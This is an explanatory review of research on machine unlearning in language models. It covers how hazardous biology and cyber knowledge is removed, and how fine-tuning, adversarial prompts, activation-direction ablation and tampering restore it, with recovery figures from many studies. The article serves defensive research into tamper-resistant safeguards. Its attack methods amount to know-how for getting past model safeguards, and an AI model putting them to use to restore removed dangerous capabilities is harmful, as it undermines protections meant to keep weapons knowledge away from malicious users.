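# Whether shaping a model's representations during training makes removed capabilities harder to recover

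## Removing a capability and measuring how hard it is to bring back

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a capability. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, where the aim was to erase personal data. With large language models, researchers more often want to erase knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. It is fairly easy to make a model fail at questions on these subjects, but anyone who can train the model further can teach the knowledge back. Researchers call this relearning, and after most unlearning methods it takes very little training. In a line of experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, researchers therefore intervene while the model is being trained, hoping that a capability removed at that stage will be harder to restore.

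### What a model learns and what developers try to remove

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that function. A small research model has tens of millions of them, and a large commercial one has hundreds of billions or more. Pretraining sets the weights using an enormous body of general text, processed in batches. After each batch, a training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The gradient gives that direction, and the learning rate controls the size of the shift.

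Training reduces the loss, which for any text is the average over tokens of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 1 in 20 chance has a loss of about 3.0, and one that gives it a 1 in 10 chance has a loss of about 2.3. A lower loss on medical articles means the model predicts them better, which researchers take as a rough sign of medical knowledge. After pretraining, fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller and more selective set of text.

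A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input is the model's representation of that input. Some unlearning methods, including RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) and circuit breaking, directly scramble the representations of dangerous text.

To remove a subject from a model, developers need a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Separating the two is a practical problem because, at the scale of pretraining, an imperfect classifier has to sort the data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) treats the true forget and retain distributions as ideals that a developer may not have access to. It divides the actual training data into confidently labelled forget text, confidently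 labelled retain text and an unlabelled remainder, which is bound to contain some of what the developer wants to remove.

The two subjects also overlap inside the network. Knowledge of how viruses infect cells is useful for designing both vaccines and weapons, and a model may use the same internal structures for both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses "entanglement" to mean the degree to which the forget and retain subjects share representations, processing pathways or parameters. The more they share, the harder it should be to damage one without harming the other. The retain cost is the wanted ability that is lost along with the unwanted.

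A model that fails a test on the subject it was meant to forget may lack the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but perform badly. *Gradient Routing* (2024) reserves the term "robust unlearning" for the first case, in which the model lacks the internal mechanisms that the task requires. Test scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers usually fine-tune the model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Hidden knowledge should return faster than knowledge the model has to learn from scratch.

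### Who can undo a removal

The main worry is open-weight models, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines as downloadable files that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute, and that nobody can recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can switch off any filter outside the model and can fine-tune the weights, which the developer cannot monitor or stop. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

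Customers of closed models have a weaker version of the same power. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting model without holding its weights. The company can inspect the examples and refuse the job, which makes tampering harder but doesn't always prevent it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point to methods for writing training data that passes such screening and still produces harmful behaviour, and Casper and colleagues observe that several published demonstrations of tampering used fine-tuning services. A closed provider still has the advantage that it can apply unlearning again after the customer's fine-tuning and before it serves the model.

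Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes made by someone who has the model's weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process laborious. On this view, the question is how much work it takes to undo them.

### Recovery cost

Suppose a developer releases a model with some capability removed, and an attacker fine-tunes it on text about the missing subject. Write $L(n)$ for the model's loss on held-out forget text after $n$ tokens of this fine-tuning. Write $L_{\text{base}}$ for the same loss in the unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size and design that trained on all the data with no removal. The recovery cost is the smallest number of tokens that closes the gap:

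$$n^{*} = \min\{\, n \ge 0 : L(n) \le L_{\text{base}} \,\}$$

If the attacker gives up after $N$ tokens without getting there, the experiment establishes only that $n^{*}$ is larger than $N$ for that attack.

An invented example shows why the measure uses the whole curve and ignores the starting point. The baseline has a forget loss of 2.50. Model A has been through an aggressive unlearning step and starts at 6.00. Under attack, its loss follows $2.30 + 3.70\,e^{-n}$, with $n$ in millions of tokens. Model B, which never saw text on the subject, starts at only 3.10, and its loss follows $2.30 + 0.80\,e^{-n/10}$.

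| Fine-tuning tokens (millions) | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 3.66 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 2.89 |
| 14 | 2.30 | 2.50 |

Model B needs about 13.9 million tokens to reach the baseline, nearly five times as many as model A, which needs about 2.9 million. A would look safer than B in tests on release day, but the curves cross after about 1.7 million tokens.

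In real models too, a higher loss after a capability is removed does not always mean slower recovery. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared two variants of a suppression method on models with 224 million parameters. One variant left the model's loss on medical articles 25.23 above the baseline, and the other left it 8.11 above. In one fine-tuning run each, the first model needed 2.47 times as many tokens to recover as a model that had only had its data filtered, and the second needed 3.35 times as many. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), the RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, yet at 1.8 billion parameters it needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as the model trained on text with the medical tokens removed.

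*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explains that unlearning methods optimise for suppressing behaviour at the current weights, whereas an attacker will change those weights. One step of the attack takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, that step lowers the attacker's loss by $\eta\lVert g\rVert^{2}$, which depends on the size of the gradient but not on how high the loss is. An unlearned model can therefore have a high loss and still have a large gradient, which lets the attack lower the loss quickly.

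How quickly a model relearns a removed capability depends on more than the knowledge it still contains. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) scaled up one group of weights and scaled down another group that multiplies it, which changed the speed of relearning but not the model's outputs. So difficulty in recovering a capability does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

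### What the number depends on

Rosati and colleagues also give the most careful general definition of recovery time, which shows how much $n^{*}$ leaves unspecified. They define it for one stated attack protocol, which fixes the trainable weights, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step sizes and the sampling of data. If an attacker can choose among many protocols, the relevant recovery time is the shortest across them.

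A badly chosen learning rate can make any model look resistant, so Rathi and Radford pick, for each model separately, the rate that reaches the baseline in the fewest steps. Glarou and Jaggi search over the schedule as well. Results also depend on the attacker's data. Shilov and colleagues fine-tune on an even mixture of forget and retain text and count the forget tokens, while Rathi and Radford use only medical articles. Token counts from these two set-ups are not comparable, even when both papers report them in millions.

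The result also depends on the attacker's budget, because a defence can look stronger than it is if the attack stops early. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than in any comparable earlier study they could find. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which is within the means of a determined amateur. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six published defences against malicious fine-tuning to four open-weight models and ran the same attack for three passes over the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Those defences are meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, not to remove knowledge, but stopping an attack early can mislead in both cases. The paper also describes earlier work in which changing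 the random seed, learning-rate schedule or fine-tuning dataset was enough to reverse the original findings on two defences.

The same result can look large or small depending on the units. Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model needed about 20 times as many tokens to recover as its filtered counterpart, but this was 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the tokens used in its pretraining.

Finally, experimenters have to decide what counts as recovery. Text loss is the easiest measure to compute and works on small models, so most experiments use it. But it is an average, so in principle a few badly mispredicted tokens could keep it high while the model predicts the rest well. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and did not find it. Multiple-choice accuracy is closer to what people mean by knowing a subject, but a small model may score near chance even with nothing removed. Free-form answers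 come closest to actual use. Rathi and Radford had another language model grade replies to common health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness, but they could do this only with their largest models.

### The WMDP benchmark

The standard multiple-choice test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues built it for more than $200,000 and describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes the public dataset as having 3,668.

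The questions are a proxy because publishing truly dangerous ones would itself be a hazard. The question writers aimed for knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind, and removed sensitive material. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

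The low-score half of that argument needs care because the score also depends on the question format. The biology portion, WMDP-Bio, covers six topics, including dual-use virology and the history of bioterrorism. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not reliably guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions in cloze format, in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. Before any fine-tuning attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than data filtering on the multiple-choice version but slightly worse on the cloze version.

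Many experiments remove knowledge of medicine or general biology instead of a hazardous subject, because training a model from scratch is expensive and the models that most research groups can afford are too small to show measurable skill at anything dangerous. It is not yet known whether results on a broad field like medicine carry over to a narrow and rare one like weapons virology.

### Three things that "shaping during training" can mean

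In the simplest setup, the model never learns the subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology before training, and Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method also belongs in this group. It starts from filtered text and adds, every 50 training steps, one step that trains the model to predict medical documents less accurately.

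A developer can also train the model to learn the subject in a separable set of weights, then delete those weights. *Gradient Routing* does this by controlling which weights each training example may change. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small group of weights in every layer, let articles labelled as biology update only those weights, and set them to zero after training.

The remaining possibility is to train the model to keep its representations of the subject separate from the rest, without deleting anything, and then remove the subject with an ordinary unlearning method.

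An experiment directly tests whether shaped representations make a removed capability harder to recover only if it shapes the representations first and unlearns the capability later. Most of the evidence comes from filtering, suppression and deletion, which combine the shaping and the removal in one step. If recovery is slow in those cases, the most likely explanation may be that the model has little left to recover, and the arrangement of its representations may play no part. A direct test would take two models that both know the subject but differ in how separately they represent it, apply the same unlearning method to each, and count the tokens an attacker needs to restore the capability. Wybitul and colleagues did the first two steps and measured how much wanted knowledge the unlearning destroyed, but they did not run a relearning attack.

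## Unlearning after training and how it is reversed

Most unlearning methods work on a finished model, because retraining a large one without the unwanted text would cost too much. Researchers who intervene during training usually compare their results with two post-hoc methods, RMU and circuit breaking. Attackers can reverse both with few resources. Some post-hoc methods from 2025 and 2026 resist relearning better, so outperforming RMU does not show that intervening during training is the best option.

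### RMU

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the WMDP benchmark. The method is based on a simple picture of a network in which the middle layers turn text into activations that encode what it is about, and the later layers use those activations to predict what comes next. If the middle layers produced the same meaningless activations for every dangerous passage, the later layers would have no useful input, even if they still held the relevant facts.

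The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy. Before starting, the developer chooses one layer, a direction $u$ and a constant $c$. In the version now in general use, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out, $u$ is a random vector of length one. Each training step uses some forget text and some retain text. Write $h(t)$ for the activations at the chosen layer when the second copy reads token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ for those of the frozen copy. The loss is

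$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^{2} \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^{2}$$

The forget term pulls the activations for all dangerous text towards the single point $c\,u$. The retain term penalises any change to the activations for harmless text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. Training alters only the chosen layer and the two before it, leaving most of the network unchanged. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers as retain text but got better results with Wikipedia articles, apparently because using the biology papers restored some of the knowledge that the forget term was removing.

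An early version of their paper called the method CUT and chose the direction differently, by comparing the model's activations when a prompt described it as a novice with those when a prompt described it as an expert. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it fell much more on the virology and computer security questions. The unlearning also looked robust. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations picked the right WMDP answer only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts found one that worked on an unmodified 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but had found none that worked on the unlearned version after 2,500.

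### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had a different aim, which was to stop a model from completing harmful answers when someone tricks it with a clever prompt. Their method also scrambles activations and also has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = c_s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,\max\{0,\ \cos(h, h_0)\} \;+\; c_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert$$

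The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops training from pushing the cosine below 0, since activations pointing the opposite way would carry the same information with the sign flipped. Only the harmful-text term counts at the start, and the weights shift until the two terms count equally at the end.

RMU pushes the representations of all dangerous passages toward the same point, whereas circuit breaking only requires each representation to move away from its original direction. Zou and colleagues found circuit breaking easier to use because RMU needs careful tuning of $c$. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breaking cut the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and one condition with no attack. The attacks changed the prompt or the activations, but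 not the weights.

### Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on the unlearned material may be teaching it again, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. By their strict standard for removal, the weights after unlearning should look the same as they would if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

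They applied unlearning to a set of facts in Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned the result on four-fifths of them (628 questions, for up to six passes), and tested it on the 157 that the attacker had not seen. They then divided its accuracy by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with all three main methods they tested, including RMU. The unlearning in these tests lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5%, but stronger unlearning hardly helped. When they strengthened RMU until retain accuracy on the dates task fell to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

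The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before removing them. Two of the methods, but not RMU, kept recovery below 35% on this set. Deeb and Roger concluded that testing on facts added by fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

### Fine-tuning on other text, and attacks without fine-tuning

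An attacker may be able to recover a removed capability without training on the removed material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which scores 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, against 64.4% for the original model. Fine-tuning on ten passages from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by construction, raised the score to 61.6%. Five passages from the forget set raised it to 62.4%, and a thousand retain passages restored it fully. A model trained only to refuse on the same subjects scored 57.0% after the ten-passage attack, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training.

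Attacks that leave the weights unchanged also recovered much of the knowledge. Placing an optimised string of text before the question raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. Removing one direction from the activations at each layer raised it to 64.7%, slightly above the original model. RMU's forget term moves the activations for all dangerous text towards a single point, so one direction can account for most of the damage, which may explain why this attack works so well. The same attack reached only 45.1% on a model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to give forget text a lower probability than it did before.

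These two studies mostly tested methods that were not designed to resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger did test one that was, Representation Noising, and still recovered the information after a wider search over learning rates and training lengths. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed the prompt, and six tampered with the activations or weights. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for some of the models, along with their scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

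| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Before any attack, circuit breaking had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, and prompt attacks had little effect on it. But tampering restored more of the removed capability than it did with RMU, so robustness to prompts is a poor predictor of robustness to an attacker who has the weights. Tamper Attack Resistance, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, was the only method to keep accuracy well below 50%, but its model could hardly hold a conversation. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading methods.

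### Forgetting that fine-tuning cannot repair

Unlearning after training can do permanent damage. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in a model's representations that distinguish lasting from temporary forgetting. They compared each layer's activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, and checked, among other things, whether the main directions of variation stayed the same.

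Their clearest contrast comes from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the text to be forgotten. They gave the 6-billion-parameter Yi model a hundred removal requests in a row. At a moderate learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and brief fine-tuning restored it to 80.0%. At six times that learning rate, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%. The main structure of the model's representations survives in the reversible cases but drifts far from the original in the irreversible ones.

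This is some evidence that lasting removal requires changing the representations, not just the outputs. But the irreversible model also lost everything else, with retain accuracy falling from 65.5% to zero and recovering only to 1.8% after relearning. Xu and colleagues define irreversible forgetting in the strict sense as damage confined to the forget set, and their clearest cases of irreversibility don't meet that definition.

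### Choosing which directions to change

A more selective approach is to identify which changes fine-tuning reverses first and avoid relying on them. Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang did this in 2025 with a method called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). When a network trains on a token, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activations entering the matrix and the gradient arriving at its output. CIR finds the most common directions across the forget text and removes them from both vectors before forming the update. Those directions tend to encode features such as grammar and general topic. Disrupting them harms the model's other abilities, and an attacker's fine-tuning soon reverses the disruption.

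Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured this effect directly. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. A simplified model of training gives the share of the change that an attack reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps as

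$$1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^{2}\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $a$ is a constant. Suppose $a\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant direction and a hundredth of that for a minor one. Ten steps then reverse 99% of the change along the dominant direction and 5% along the minor one.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the mean activation and the top few components before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor directions. They combined MCU and CIR with RMU and with "MLP breaking", a method closely related to circuit breaking that makes the outputs of certain sublayers orthogonal to their original outputs. They then used Deeb and Roger's attack, training for up to 100 passes over four-fifths of the forgotten questions. Accuracy in the table is the average probability the model assigned to the right answer on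 the remaining fifth.

| Method | Cyber, before attack | Cyber, after | Bio, before attack | Bio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

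Most of the improvement over plain MLP breaking comes from CIR, with a smaller gain from MCU. Without CIR, MCU has little effect, lowering RMU's post-attack cybersecurity score from 54.6% to 53.9%. Combining CIR and MCU barely reduces general ability. In the cybersecurity run, MMLU was 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 52.8% after RMU alone.

The choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the top ones, the cybersecurity score after the attack was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. They also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned model's activations to match the original's. The full combination ended at only 28.7%.

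The size of the gain is uncertain. The two question sets contain 203 and 144 questions, so the held-out fifths have only about 41 and 29. CIR also beat MCU on cybersecurity, reaching 28.5%, when combined with an older technique that looks for weights where small changes make little difference to the loss, although this combination did worse on biology. Xiao and colleagues ran the CIR experiments themselves, so the comparison depends on how well they tuned a rival method.

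Layered unlearning, proposed by Qian and colleagues in 2025, also defends against an attacker who holds part of the forgotten material. The developer divides the forget set into parts and removes them in stages. With two parts, A and B, the first stage removes A while training the model to keep B, and the second removes both. The model then suppresses A in two ways and B in only one, so fine-tuning on B should undo the second stage but leave A hidden. The method does not give B the same protection, because an attacker with text from A can work against both layers of suppression.

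### Distance from the original weights

In 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues argued from experiments on image classifiers that unlearning is harder to reverse when it moves the weights further from their original values, and they built methods that encourage this. The extreme version of this approach would be to train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model, which is a form of distillation.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until its weights had moved a distance of 404, compared with 26 for RMU. The noisy model still scored 56.2% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, only slightly below the original model's 58.3%.

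What matters in their account is which weights move. Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates the input that the weight multiplies. If an input is active on forget text and nearly silent on retain text, then an attacker who has only retain text cannot easily repair a change to its weights. For a weight $W_{ij}$ whose input has average activation $x_j^{f}$ on forget text and $x_j^{r}$ on retain text, they define two importance scores:

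$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}}$$

Let $D$ be the vector of squared changes that unlearning made to each weight. The forget-retain alignment gap is $\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$. It is high when unlearning has changed the weights that matter for the forget text but not those that matter for the retain text. Random noise changes both kinds equally, so its gap is close to zero.

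Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and the amount of knowledge an attack recovered was −0.78, where −1 would be perfect prediction, compared with −0.36 for distance. Chen and colleagues designed one of the methods in the sample around their score, which could have inflated its correlation, but without that method's models the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance. The score distinguishes selective methods from diffuse ones better than it ranks the diffuse ones, which include RMU and NPO.

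Their method based on this principle sets about 3% of the weights in certain sublayers to zero, choosing those with high $F$ and low $R$. It resists attack but considerably reduces the model's general ability. On the Qwen model, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain text left the score at 41.7%. With RMU, the score rose from 47.9% to 55.2% after fine-tuning. However, the method also lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, and a cybersecurity score of 42.9% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

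### How the attack changes the result

Chen and colleagues also varied the attack, mostly on 1-billion-parameter models made to forget facts about fictional people. They measured how much of a memorised answer the model could reproduce unaided, on a scale from 0 to 1. One RMU model scored 0.035 before any attack. The slowest of five learning rates raised its score to 0.047, and twice that rate raised it to 0.461. At the fastest rate the score was only 0.134, because the attack badly damaged the model.

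The choice of optimiser had just as large an effect. At the fastest learning rate, one optimiser raised the RMU model to 0.597 while another left it at 0.035. The attacker's data mattered too. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter RMU model raised it from 0.034 to 0.058 with retain text, 0.075 with forget text, and 0.810 with both together. Part of that difference comes from run length, since one pass over the forget text alone took only about 50 steps. Even so, testing the two kinds of text only separately would have missed the attack that worked.

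### What remains of the gap

The same experiments include a model that never saw the facts to be forgotten, which provides a baseline for measuring how far post-hoc unlearning falls short of never having learned them. The table shows four 1-billion-parameter models as an attacker fine-tunes them on forget and retain text together.

| Passes over the attack data | Never trained on the facts | RMU | NPO | Selective zeroing |
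|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

A model never trained on the facts needs ten passes to reach 0.365, while the RMU model needs less than one. Interpolating between the rows gives about four and a half passes for NPO and about five and a half for selective zeroing. An attacker therefore needs roughly half as many passes to undo the better post-hoc methods as to teach the facts to a model never trained on them. Selective zeroing takes about one more pass to undo than NPO, but its score for general usefulness is much lower, at 0.405, against 0.568 for NPO and 0.593 for the model never trained on the facts.

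RMU is a weak baseline on this evidence, which matters for any experiment that uses it as the main comparison. NPO is not reliably stronger, because a model unlearned with it recovered almost all of its original cybersecurity score under the much longer attack that Xiao and colleagues used. The fictional facts may also make every method in the table look more effective than it is, because the models learned those facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looks too good in that case.

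For real hazardous knowledge, comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the material would require a separate pretraining run, so experimenters often compare it with chance instead. The combination of MLP breaking, CIR and MCU ended 1.4 percentage points above chance on biology and 6.6 on cybersecurity, which suggests that little hidden knowledge is left for this kind of attack to uncover. But the attacker's questions were chosen so that they could not teach the held-out answers. The test therefore doesn't estimate how much new text an attacker would need to teach the model the subject again, which determines how hard the knowledge is to recover.

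## Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Most post-hoc methods leave a model's weights close to where pretraining put them, which may be why fine-tuning undoes the unlearning so quickly. A developer could instead train a new network to imitate the unlearned model, which keeps its behaviour but not its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that such copies relearn removed capabilities much more slowly than the models they imitate. In some cases they relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data, the usual standard of comparison.

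The technique is called distillation. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position in a text is the single token that came next. In distillation, the target is the full set of probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible next tokens. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

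$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. Companies mostly use distillation to make smaller models that are cheaper to run, but in these experiments the student was usually the same size as the teacher.

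### Matching a model that never learned the subject

Ideally, an unlearned model would behave exactly as if it had never seen the forget set. To test how much protection this ideal behaviour would give, Lee and colleagues trained an "oracle" on data that left out the unwanted subject, then trained other models to match its outputs. The procedure has no practical use for developers, since anyone who had an oracle could simply release it.

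They ran the experiment on two tasks, with small models based on Google's Gemma 2 design.

| | Language task | Arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Retain subject | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget subject | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the unfiltered baseline | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | About 100 million tokens of sums and English text |
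| Training of the oracle | 1 billion tokens of English | The same amount, with English text replacing the forget problems |
| Relearning attack | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

Next they trained two students to match the oracle on both retain and forget data. One started from the unfiltered baseline, which could already predict Korean or multiply, and the other from random weights. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero. This took far more training than ordinary unlearning, since the language task required a full pass over the pretraining data.

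Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on the forget subject for 500 steps. They repeated each attack at ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each step. The student that started from the baseline quickly regained the skill. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle did. That student had processed a lot of Korean text during distillation, but it was trained to match the predictions of a model that had never learned Korean.

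The chain rule explains how two models with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds. Let $r$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the model's outputs, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The gradient with respect to the weights is $g = J^{\top} r$, and the larger it is, the faster the attack lowers the loss. Two models with identical outputs have the same $r$, but they can have very different $J$, because $J$ depends on the weights and therefore on how the model was trained, and tests of behaviour at release cannot detect this difference.

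The experiment does not show what the student inherits from the baseline's weights. Lee and colleagues infer that the weights still contain the capability, which is plausible, but the student that relearned quickly had also received much more training than the one that relearned slowly. A useful control would be a model pretrained on English and some third language, then matched to the same oracle. If it also learned Korean quickly, the explanation would be that well-trained weights adapt faster in general. The scale of the weights could also contribute, since Rosati and colleagues changed relearning speed just by rescaling weights without changing the outputs.

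### Distilling an unlearned model

In practice the teacher has to be an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues call this two-stage procedure Unlearn-and-Distill, and they tried it with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU as the unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on forget data while lowering it on retain data. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads forget data.

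Maximum entropy worked well on both tasks. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, though accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to 79.5%. Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using the original pretraining data and as many update steps as pretraining had taken.

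Models that had only been unlearned recovered quickly under attack. The distilled copies recovered much more slowly, in some cases following nearly the same curve as the model trained on filtered data. This recovery was slow only in relative terms, since the attack was strong enough to bring even the arithmetic oracle to about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division.

On arithmetic, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on the forget problems and only 62% on the retain problems. Its distilled copy relearned faster than the other copies, although still more slowly than the RMU model itself. Lee and colleagues attribute the faster relearning to the teacher's poor trade-off between forgetting and retaining. A student learns from all the probabilities in the teacher's output, so a skill that the teacher has only partly suppressed can pass to the student. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different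 Domains* (2026) gives independent evidence of this kind of transfer. Its students acquired some of a teacher's knowledge about domains absent from their own training data, although that knowledge was often fragile.

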